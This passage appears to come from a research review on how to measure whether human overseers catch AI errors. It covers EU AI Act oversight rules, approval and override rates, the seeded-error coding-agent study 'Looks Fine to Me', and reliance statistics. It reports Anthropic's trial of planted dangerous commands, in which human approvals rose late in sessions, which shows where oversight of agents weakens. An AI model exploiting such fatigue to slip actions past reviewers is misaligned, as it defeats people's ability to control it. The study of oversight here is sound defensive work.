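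**Skill** generally helps, as it did for the experienced radiologists. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast among clinicians who used an AI to review children's records. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians did so 67% of the time, though that comparison rests on only ten decisions. But Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference with heart sounds.

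Skilled people may also resist bad advice partly because they resist advice in general. Liu compared an experiment in which non-experts judged art with one in which people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology judged skin conditions. When participants started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the dermatology group kept their answer 85% of the time and the art group 67%. But when participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the dermatology group switched only 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain these results. An overseer who hardly ever changes an answer will look good while the AI is failing but will gain almost nothing from it the rest of the time.

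**Time and authority** affect whether overseers can check the AI's output and override it. A breast radiologist with three minutes per patient cannot investigate a suspicious result, and a hotline worker who could not override the score would have had to send every family in the top group for investigation. None of these studies varied time or authority separately. Having both is not enough, since participants in the heart-sound experiment did and still followed a broken AI almost half the time.

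Even a skilled overseer can't detect some failures by seeing one case at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see these alerts one patient at a time, and a false alert looks like ordinary caution. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such failures because they can follow a system's results across many patients.

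## What do approval records, review times and self-reports show?

Following an AI's results across many cases, as a hospital could with its sepsis alerts, takes time and data on outcomes. Most organizations have only records of the review itself. The property company, for example, might have a list naming Ana and Ben as overseers, their training certificates, the share of replies each approves, the minutes each spends per reply, a log of the files they open, and a questionnaire about how much they trust the AI. An inspector could read all of these records without learning that Ana catches nine in ten wrong dates and Ben catches only one in ten.

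### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets the oversight rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring, credit scoring or education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider (the company that develops the system) must make it possible for overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
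- stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar

Another article requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to choose competent overseers.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include the radiologist's tool. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow setup of national authorities.

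The Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems "effectively", so nominal oversight should not satisfy it, but it is harder to prove whether a company's oversight is effective or nominal. Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. But the article asks only that overseers stay aware of the bias, and awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to prove. One bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias was the cause, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. They also point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload.

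An inspector could use a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give sample items: someone has told the overseer about overtrust, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. The property company could tick all three for Ben. An inspector could instead have overseers work with the system for a set period and record whether they detect its errors. That requires specialists, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing where the answers are unclear. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

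One such standard is being drafted. In August 2026, Germany's standards institute, DIN, published a draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment. Its clause on awareness of automation bias and its clause on testing for it together take up less than a page, so companies will probably have to work out much of the testing themselves. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), already recommends building a "forced error mode" into high-risk systems to test the people who use them, though its guide is not binding. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into a list of guiding questions for developers of hiring software, drawn up with a bank. It leaves empirical evaluation of the list to future work.

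### A name and a certificate

A named overseer gives an organization someone to contact and hold responsible, but the name doesn't show that this person is paying attention or can change anything. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes common mistaken assumptions about oversight and gives a case for each. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, who was there to supervise the car, had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also noted that Uber's design did too little to make sure the driver was overseeing the car.

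Other overseers pay attention but have no power. In 2020, the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

These lapses may not be unusual. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study in which Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the functions these policies assign to them. Gaube and colleagues warn that simply having overseers can create an illusion of control. When something fails, the organization may blame the overseer for a problem caused by the design.

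A training certificate shows that someone took a course and, if the course ended with a test, what they knew at the time. A missing certificate may be more informative. The EDPS describes judges and police officers in the Basque Country who reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and who sometimes followed it uncritically. But the doctors in one of the trials described earlier had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they still reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained errors. A doctor who knows that people tend to over-rely on AI still has to work out which outputs are wrong.

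The EDPS recommends that training include real cases in which the system failed, because research has found that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. AESIA wants an assessment to accompany the training. Both would make a training certificate better evidence of an overseer's competence, at least until an update changes where the system fails.

### Approval and override rates

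Approval and override rates show what an overseer does more directly, because they describe decisions. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess domestic violence risk. When outside auditors examined it, they found that officers had gone along with its recommendations 95% of the time. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also questions whether officers were judging for themselves.

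The rate alone cannot answer that question. Every override is either a caught error or a false alarm, so the number of caught errors cannot be larger than the number of overrides. Dividing both by the number of errors gives a ceiling:

$$\text{detection rate} \le \frac{\text{override rate}}{\text{AI's error rate}}$$

If VioGén were wrong in 20% of cases, officers who overrode it in 5% could have caught at most a quarter of its errors. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, they could have caught anywhere from none to all of them. An override rate can therefore never prove that oversight is working, though a low one can prove that it is failing if the AI's error rate is known from another source. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts was weak evidence for the same reason.

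A high override rate can mislead too. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject and correct outputs, but cautions that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight and that someone should also review individual cases. The breast radiologists who dismissed most of their tool's extra marks after a brief look would have had a high override rate, even though they did little to check whether the tool was right.

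Approval and override rates also reflect what an organization permits. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisors could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate in those offices would reflect the managers' conduct more than the quality of the algorithm or the advisors' judgment. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without proper review.

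Overseers who override freely may still do so for the wrong reasons. The EDPS describes an EU study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

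### An experiment with known errors

Researchers have to know where the errors are to find out which records track whether people detect them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues planted the errors themselves and recorded far more than a company normally would. Their 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent error for another, and code with a visible error for the third. The order varied between participants.

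Before participants could hand over a task, the code had to pass an automatic check. Code with a silent error passed, while code with a visible error failed and produced a comment explaining the problem. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functionality. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight:

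| Kind | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioral | What people visibly did to check | Code inspection, test runs, questions to the agent, rereading the task |
| Effective | Whether people dealt with the seeded error | Fixed or not fixed |

Participants easily spotted the visible errors. Of the 71 tasks with a silent error and a usable result, they fixed 28, or 39%. Programmers doing ordinary work might do better or worse. Two thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong, which should make people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, but one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

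### Time per case

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Time looks like a good measure until the tasks are separated:

| What the silent error did | Fixed | Average time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.1 |
| Dropped members who attended several classes | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.1 |
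| Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.0 |
| Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.3 |
| Separated tags that differed only in capital letters | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.8 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.5 |

People spent over two minutes longer on the class schedule than on the refunds, but only one person fixed the schedule, while nine fixed the refunds. A manager who compared average times would wrongly conclude that the schedule was better reviewed.

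Some of the extra time on successful tasks must also come after participants find the error, when they fix it and test the new version, so the comparison can't show how much longer careful checking takes. Detection can also fall while review time stays the same. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent as long on the trained model's answers as on the original model's, but caught far fewer errors.

Very short review times are better evidence. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that military officers in an active conflict approved an AI's targeting outputs in as little as 20 seconds, mainly confirming one demographic characteristic without examining how the system had classified the person. Nobody could have reviewed the classification in that time. The time a real check needs depends on the decision. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than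 judging whether it shows an offense. A company can use review times to rule out a real check only if it knows how long one takes.

### Activity logs

A log can prove that an overseer never opened a file. It is much weaker evidence that someone who did open the file checked the right thing. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, participants did at least one check beyond the required one. The researchers traced how far those checks got:

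| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognized the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, which makes 28.

In the refund task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance would not be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not necessarily reveal it. A log would record all three as test runs. Some participants also asked the agent to check its own code, which a log would record as verification although it added no independent judgment.

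Counting checks would also have hidden the participants' improvement. They made extra checks on 92% of silent-error tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of errors they recognized rose from 31% to 54%. The improvement may have come from seeing their first results or from practice.

A company would struggle to score its logs this way. The researchers knew what each error was, so they could tell whether a test could reveal it. They also read participants' messages and code by hand, and two of them agreed on 75% of a sample.

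Software that measures activity could rank overseers in the wrong order. On tasks where participants fixed the silent error, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% where they missed it. They were probably reading the code or thinking about unusual cases, but in an office, the same pause could mean that someone has left their desk.

Eye and body sensors did no better. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured heart activity and breathing. Across all participants, those who fixed a silent error shifted their gaze less often. But the 16 who fixed one silent error and missed the other shifted their gaze slightly more often on the task they got right. The watch's measures did not reliably separate fixed errors from missed ones, and mainly showed participants becoming calmer over the session.

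### Confidence and trust questionnaires

Confidence ratings show what overseers believe, but in *Looks Fine to Me* they were a poor guide to whether participants had fixed the error. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed a silent error. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, after they had seen their real results, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94, and the researchers found no evidence that calibration had improved.

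Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not generally check more. Participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so someone who had just found an error had good reason to feel thorough.

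Participants' own ratings of their programming skill were related to their success. Beginners fixed 17% of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so employers who choose overseers for their familiarity with AI tools may not get better overseers.

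Questionnaires about trust are less directly tied to particular outputs, and people do not always act in line with their answers. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who were never told the right answers rated a consistently wrong advisor as less accurate than a consistently right one, but followed its advice just as readily.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make overseers check more carefully for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible one, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This would fit what some participants said in interviews, that an obvious mistake made them suspicious of what followed.

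The samples were small. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, and two more successes among the 11 would have raised the success rate from 9% to 27%. The two groups also had different mixes of tasks, although the difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They call the result suggestive.

Fading suspicion doesn't easily explain the 9% either. Participants who met the silent error before the visible one in a round fixed about 39% of the silent errors, so people whose extra alertness had faded should have returned to roughly that level, not fallen far below it. This comparison is imperfect too, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure. Chance probably accounts for part of the gap.

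If the effect is real, the results of an audit depend on its timing. A company that audits its overseers just after a well-known error would find them at their most careful, and the result might no longer hold after a few routine approvals.

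## Which measures capture how an overseer has adapted?

An auditor who knows which dates were wrong can see that Ana catches nine in ten of them and Ben one in ten, but not what Ben has learned that makes him miss so many. He may be unable to recognize a wrong date, or he may notice odd dates and let them through because odd dates usually turn out to be right. He may trust every reply, or only those with a high confidence score. Researchers have measures that separate some of these explanations, but most require more than a list of accepted and rejected outputs. For example, they may require the overseer's own answer before seeing the AI's, or a count of how many outputs the overseer had already reviewed.

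### Ability to tell, and readiness to object

The usual statistics for sensitivity and response bias, the two influences that signal detection theory separates, are d-prime and the criterion, *c*:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

$$c = -0.5 \times [\,z(\text{detection rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\,]$$

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −1.64 and 95% becomes 1.64. A d-prime of zero means the overseer rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. A positive *c* means the overseer leans toward approving.

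If Ana and Ben each have a false alarm rate of 2%, Ana has a d-prime of 3.34 and a criterion of 0.39, and Ben has a d-prime of 0.77 and a criterion of 1.67. Ben is much worse at telling wrong dates from right ones, and he also needs stronger evidence before he objects.

The same arithmetic helps interpret Anthropic's trial of planted commands, in which testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused safe commands at each stage, so the false alarm rates below are assumptions. The 3% rate roughly matches a 97% approval rate if nearly all commands are safe.

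| Stage | Detection rate | False alarm rate (assumed) | d-prime | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 prompts, false alarms steady | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 prompts, false alarms fall | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |

Late in the session, testers refuse only 5% of dangerous commands. If they still refuse 3% of safe commands, they have lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. If that false alarm rate has fallen to 0.5%, they can tell them apart as well as before but have become readier to approve. Fatigue would probably mainly lower d-prime, while a reasoned belief that the agent is safe would probably mainly raise *c*.

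A higher criterion is not necessarily a mistake. Its best value depends on the share of outputs that are wrong, *p*, and on what each kind of mistake costs:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}\right)$$

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A criterion of 1.42 is then right for a tester who thinks letting a dangerous command through is about 270 times as bad as refusing a safe one, while 2.11 is right if the ratio is about 140. A tester who kept the ratio at 270 would be right to move to 2.11 after learning that only one command in 1,900 is dangerous. Fifty safe prompts in a row are a poor reason to conclude that the rate is this low, because an agent with one dangerous command in 1,000 will produce such a run 95% of the time.

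These formulas assume that the evidence the overseer sees follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. They also break down for small samples. Each tester saw only one planted command, so each tester's detection rate was either 0% or 100%, and *z* is infinite at both values. An auditor would have to pool the testers' results, which can hide differences between them. For example, pooling Ana's and Ben's results gives a d-prime of 2.05, which doesn't accurately describe either of them.

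The statistics also depend on which outputs count as wrong. Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and point out that a researcher must first choose a standard of fairness. An overseer with a different standard would appear to raise false alarms.

### Errors in what the AI leaves out

An overseer can have a high overall detection rate while missing every error of one kind. In the Moscow study of head scans, a radiologist who dismissed all 293 of the tools' false flags but overlooked all 45 bleeds the tools missed would still have caught 87% of the tools' errors. An auditor should therefore calculate the detection rate separately for false flags and misses.

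Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for the habit of taking the absence of a flag from an AI tool as evidence that the patient is fine, however often the tool misses things. They expect the habit to grow as clinicians come to trust the tool. It is also hard to detect in records, because the record of a missed diagnosis will show that a clinician overlooked something but not that an AI was involved. The paper is a conceptual proposal with no data of its own, though the experiments on rare cancers and computer aids are consistent with it.

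Karraz and Shahin also argue that making clinicians answer first cannot counter this habit, because they have nothing to respond to when the tool flags nothing. That is true if clinicians give a first answer only when the tool has flagged something. If they record a first answer for every case, an auditor can see how often they drop a finding of their own when the tool flags nothing.

### Reliance split by who was right

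Suppose an overseer approves a wrong diagnosis. The AI may have talked the overseer out of the right answer, or the overseer may have had it wrong from the start. The detection rate treats these cases alike, as does the usual definition of over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues, whose approach *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes, separate them by recording the person's own answer before the AI's appears. They then calculate two rates:

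$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Low relative AI reliance suggests that the overseer has learned to dismiss the AI, as the breast radiologists had. Low relative self-reliance suggests that the overseer has learned to defer to it.

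The counts in this worked example come from a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 259 primary care physicians and medical students classified 21 photographs of children's eardrums as normal or as showing one of two kinds of middle ear disease. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made up the scores so that they pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

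| First answer | AI | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 784 | 746 |
| Right | Wrong | 148 | 174 |
| Right | Right | 2,848 | 284 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 411 |

Relative AI reliance is 784 out of 1,530, or 51%. Relative self-reliance is 148 out of 322, or 46%. If someone followed the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of whether it was right, the two rates would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 97%, so participants apparently gave up their own answer about as readily when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

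Participants ended with a wrong diagnosis in 585 of the 777 cases where the AI was wrong. In 411 of those, they had been wrong before they saw the AI's scores, and in the other 174 they had been right. The 585 is the relevant count for how many errors reach patients, and the 174 for whether the AI pulls people away from right answers.

Participants dropped an answer that both they and the AI had gotten right in 284 of 3,132 cases (9%), so some of the other changes would probably have happened without the AI too. These counts imply 70% accuracy with the AI, but the paper reports 75%. If 75% is right, relative AI reliance could be as high as about 67%.

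#### The same results as odds

Hedman and colleagues report their results with measures from another approach, developed by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, that uses odds. Their *automation bias* figure divides the cases where people gave up a right answer by the cases where they kept it, which is 174/148, or 1.2. Their *detrimental algorithmic aversion* figure divides the cases where people failed to adopt the AI's right answer by the cases where they did, which comes to about 0.95. Each carries the same information as one of Schemmer's rates. A third figure, *technological impact*, compares the odds of a wrong diagnosis without and with the AI:

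$$\text{technological impact} = \frac{1{,}985/3{,}454}{1{,}615/3{,}824} \approx 1.4$$

A value above 1 means that people made fewer mistakes with the AI.

When automation bias is expressed as odds, a value below 1 means only that people kept a right answer more often than they gave it up, though it is easy to misread as no bias. The most experienced physicians, with at least 11 years of practice, had a value of 0.9, and Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead them. But on the three photographs where the AI was wrong, this group's accuracy fell from 56% without the AI to 36% with it.

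Converted back into rates, self-reliance was roughly 53% for experienced physicians and 42% for medical students, and AI reliance was roughly 60% and 48%. Greater or lesser trust in the AI could not by itself explain why experienced physicians did better on both. They seem to have been somewhat better at judging whether they or the AI was right. All of this depends on three wrong suggestions, and people working alone also found those photographs harder than the rest.

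#### Why both rates are needed

Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can make a bad change look good. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important features. But people who saw examples had become more willing to follow the AI in general, and their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation.

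Combining the rates can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised by 2 to 4 percentage points the share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. But people corrected the AI's errors no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations made people better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people accept more of its advice tends to raise a combined score.

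In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) use such measures to build profiles of users. They applied the measures to about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies, and identified people who anchor on their own first answer and people with automation bias.

All these measures depend on an answer the overseer gives before seeing the AI's output, which 20 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* collected. But asking for this answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so an overseer who normally sees the AI's output first may rely on it more at work than in the test.

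### How the overseer reads the confidence score

*Learning to Trust* measures what people have learned about a confidence score with the *expected calibration error*. Developers normally use this statistic to compare an AI's stated confidence with its accuracy. Here it compares the AI's accuracy with people's beliefs about its accuracy, one band of scores at a time:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{perceived accuracy}_m\,\bigr|$$

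In this formula, *n* is the total number of outputs and *n*ₘ is the number in band *m*. Perceived accuracy is the share of the band's outputs that the person judged right. An example with 1,000 of the AI's replies to tenants shows how it works.

| AI's confidence | Replies | AI right | Employee accepts | Gap | Gap × share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 600 | 97% | 99% | 2 points | 1.2 |
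| About 80% | 300 | 90% | 96% | 6 points | 1.8 |
| About 60% | 100 | 55% | 85% | 30 points | 3.0 |

The total is 6 points, and half of it comes from a tenth of the replies. This employee has learned to read high scores well but trusts a score of 60% far too much. A manager who saw only the total would miss that, so the gap should be reported for each score band. Each gap should keep its plus or minus sign, because the formula treats too much and too little trust the same.

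In *Learning to Trust*, the error was lower in the last ten rounds than in the first ten in all four groups. The measure works less well when scores are less informative than in that experiment, because a single band then mixes right and wrong outputs. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of the replies in a band and the employee has no time to check any of them. Accepting them all may be sensible, but it produces a 10-point gap. An employee who rejected one reply in ten at random would have no gap, even though most of the rejected replies would be right. Asking overseers how likely they think an output is to be right would measure their beliefs separately from their decisions.

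The detection and false alarm rates for a band measure how well the employee can tell right replies from wrong ones within it, which a gap of zero also doesn't show.

### Change over time

All the measures so far can come from a single session, whereas adaptation happens over many. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that few studies have followed how people's reliance develops. The simplest way to do so is to divide an overseer's work into stretches, such as every 500 outputs, and calculate the detection rate for each:

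$$D_k = \frac{\text{wrong outputs caught in stretch } k}{\text{wrong outputs in stretch } k}$$

An auditor can use hit and false alarm rates to track two measures as exposure grows: d-prime, which is how well the overseer tells errors from correct outputs, and the criterion *c*, which is how reluctant they are to flag an error. If d-prime falls, the overseer may be tired or out of practice. If *c* rises while d-prime holds steady, the overseer has probably come to expect fewer errors.

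A comparison of detection rates between stages should follow the same people, unlike the comparison of 17% with 5% in Anthropic's trial. To have a good chance of telling these rates apart, a study would need about 100 wrong outputs at each stage. If the AI is wrong once in 100 outputs, that means 10,000 outputs per stage.

Another useful measure is how long overseers take to adjust when the AI changes. One way to calculate it is to count the outputs they review after the change before their detection rate returns to, say, 90% of its earlier level and stays there. Liu's reanalysis of the chess experiment uses a similar definition.

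The number of outputs an overseer needs to see before adapting depends on the AI's error rate as well as on the overseer. Someone who has to come across five errors before changing a habit will need about 25 outputs if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and about 500 if it is wrong 1% of the time. To compare two overseers fairly, an auditor should therefore also count the errors each has come across since the change. To measure the damage, the auditor should count the errors that got through before the overseer adapted.

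Overseers also need time to adjust when an AI improves. If an update lets the property company's AI read lease addenda, an employee who keeps working out those dates by hand will waste time but won't let any errors through. The detection rate would look perfect, and the outdated habit would show up only in the false alarm rate or the time spent on those leases.

### Better than what?

None of these measures shows whether the review is worth having, because that requires a comparison with what would happen without the overseer or without the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible criteria for successful oversight: that the overseer and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, or that they are at least as accurate as people working without the AI.

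The study's participants never met both criteria at once, missing the first while the AI was still reliable and the second once it began to fail.

Each criterion is easy to meet in some conditions. An AI that is always wrong is no challenge to beat. In contrast, if the AI is much better than people, an overseer who approves everything will beat the unassisted baseline without overseeing anything. A demanding test therefore uses whichever of the two is better:

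$$\text{augmentation} = \text{team} - \text{people alone}$$

$$\text{synergy} = \text{team} - \max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})$$

In the eardrum study, participants scored 64% alone and 75% with an AI that was right 86% of the time. Augmentation, which compares the assisted score with people alone, was therefore +11 points, while synergy, which here compares it with the AI alone, was −11 points. Reporting only one of these measures would make the result look like either a success or a failure. Part of the gain may come from seeing the photographs twice.

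This pattern is common. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

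*Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision tasks, which most resemble oversight, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

Later evidence points against reading that last result as a sign that newer AI was closing the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, plausible range −0.52 to −0.18).

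Vaccaro and colleagues also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory because the studies differed in many other ways. Their human checks on the agents' work also covered only 30 papers at each step.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis included the AI working alone. In the rest, more than nine in ten, researchers could test whether the AI helped people but not whether people added anything to what the AI could do alone, which is usually the question that matters for oversight.

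### Simple rates or expected loss?

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and so do the comparisons above. A measure of *expected loss* gives each mistake its cost. For an AI that is wrong with probability *p*, an overseer with detection rate *D* and false alarm rate *F* lets through an average loss per output of

$$p\,(1-D)\,L + (1-p)\,F\,r$$

where *L* is the loss from an error that gets through and *r* is the cost of rejecting a right output. Suppose that a wrong date costs 500 minutes and a needless rejection 10. With 1% of dates wrong, Ana's reviews leave an average loss of 0.7 minutes per reply and Ben's leave 4.7. The difference shows how much extra checking time Ana's accuracy is worth, which is up to 4 minutes per reply. No one could get that from her d-prime.

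In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly against simple rates, because the usual definitions of reliance can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a team does worse than the AI alone, its members should apparently have followed the AI more often. But most of the same team's mistakes may have come from accepting the AI's wrong answers, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

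Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's. Suppose an employee works out 100 dates and then sees the AI's versions. The employee and the AI agree on 80, all correct, and disagree on 20. Ten of those 20 involve leases with an addendum, and the employee is right on all ten. The AI is right on the other ten. The employee then follows the AI on five of the leases with an addendum and seven of the others.

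| | Dates right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI alone, or employee alone | 90 |
| Employee's final answers | 92 |
| Ideal choices, following the AI as often as the employee did | 98 |
| Ideal choices | 100 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on 10 of the 20 disagreements, and the employee follows it on 12. Guo and colleagues call this over-reliance, a term that here refers to how often the employee follows the AI rather than to accepting a single wrong output. Choosing well could add at most 10 correct dates. Following the AI too often loses 2 of them, a *reliance loss* of 20%. Following it on the wrong leases loses another 6, a *discrimination loss* of 60%. The employee achieved the remaining 20% of the possible gain.

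From simple counts, a manager would see that the employee accepted five wrong dates and rejected three right ones, and might warn the employee to trust the AI less. That would hardly help, because if the employee followed the AI on only 10 disagreements but chose them no better, the result would still be about 92. Teaching the employee to look for an addendum could gain eight dates.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments in this way, including one by Bansal and colleagues with LSAT questions. In that experiment, people relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

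In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. Even the ideal decision-maker could barely improve on the AI alone, so the experiment could hardly have shown that a person added anything. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating how much improvement is possible before testing ways to improve reliance. Telling people how accurate the AI was reduced the discrimination loss more than showing them a heat map of the words that had influenced the AI.

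The method also scores a mistake by its consequences. If the person's and the AI's answers are equally likely to be right, choosing one over the other doesn't change expected accuracy, whereas a rate would still count a wrong choice as over- or under-reliance.

When every case is different, as with written reviews, the method's ideal score has to be estimated, because no one can observe how often a given kind of case goes each way. The simplest estimate is too high because it treats chance outcomes as if they could have been predicted, so Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious one. Their ideal decision-maker also chooses only between the overseer's answer and the AI's, so the method can't detect cases in which both are wrong, which happened 455 times in the eardrum study.

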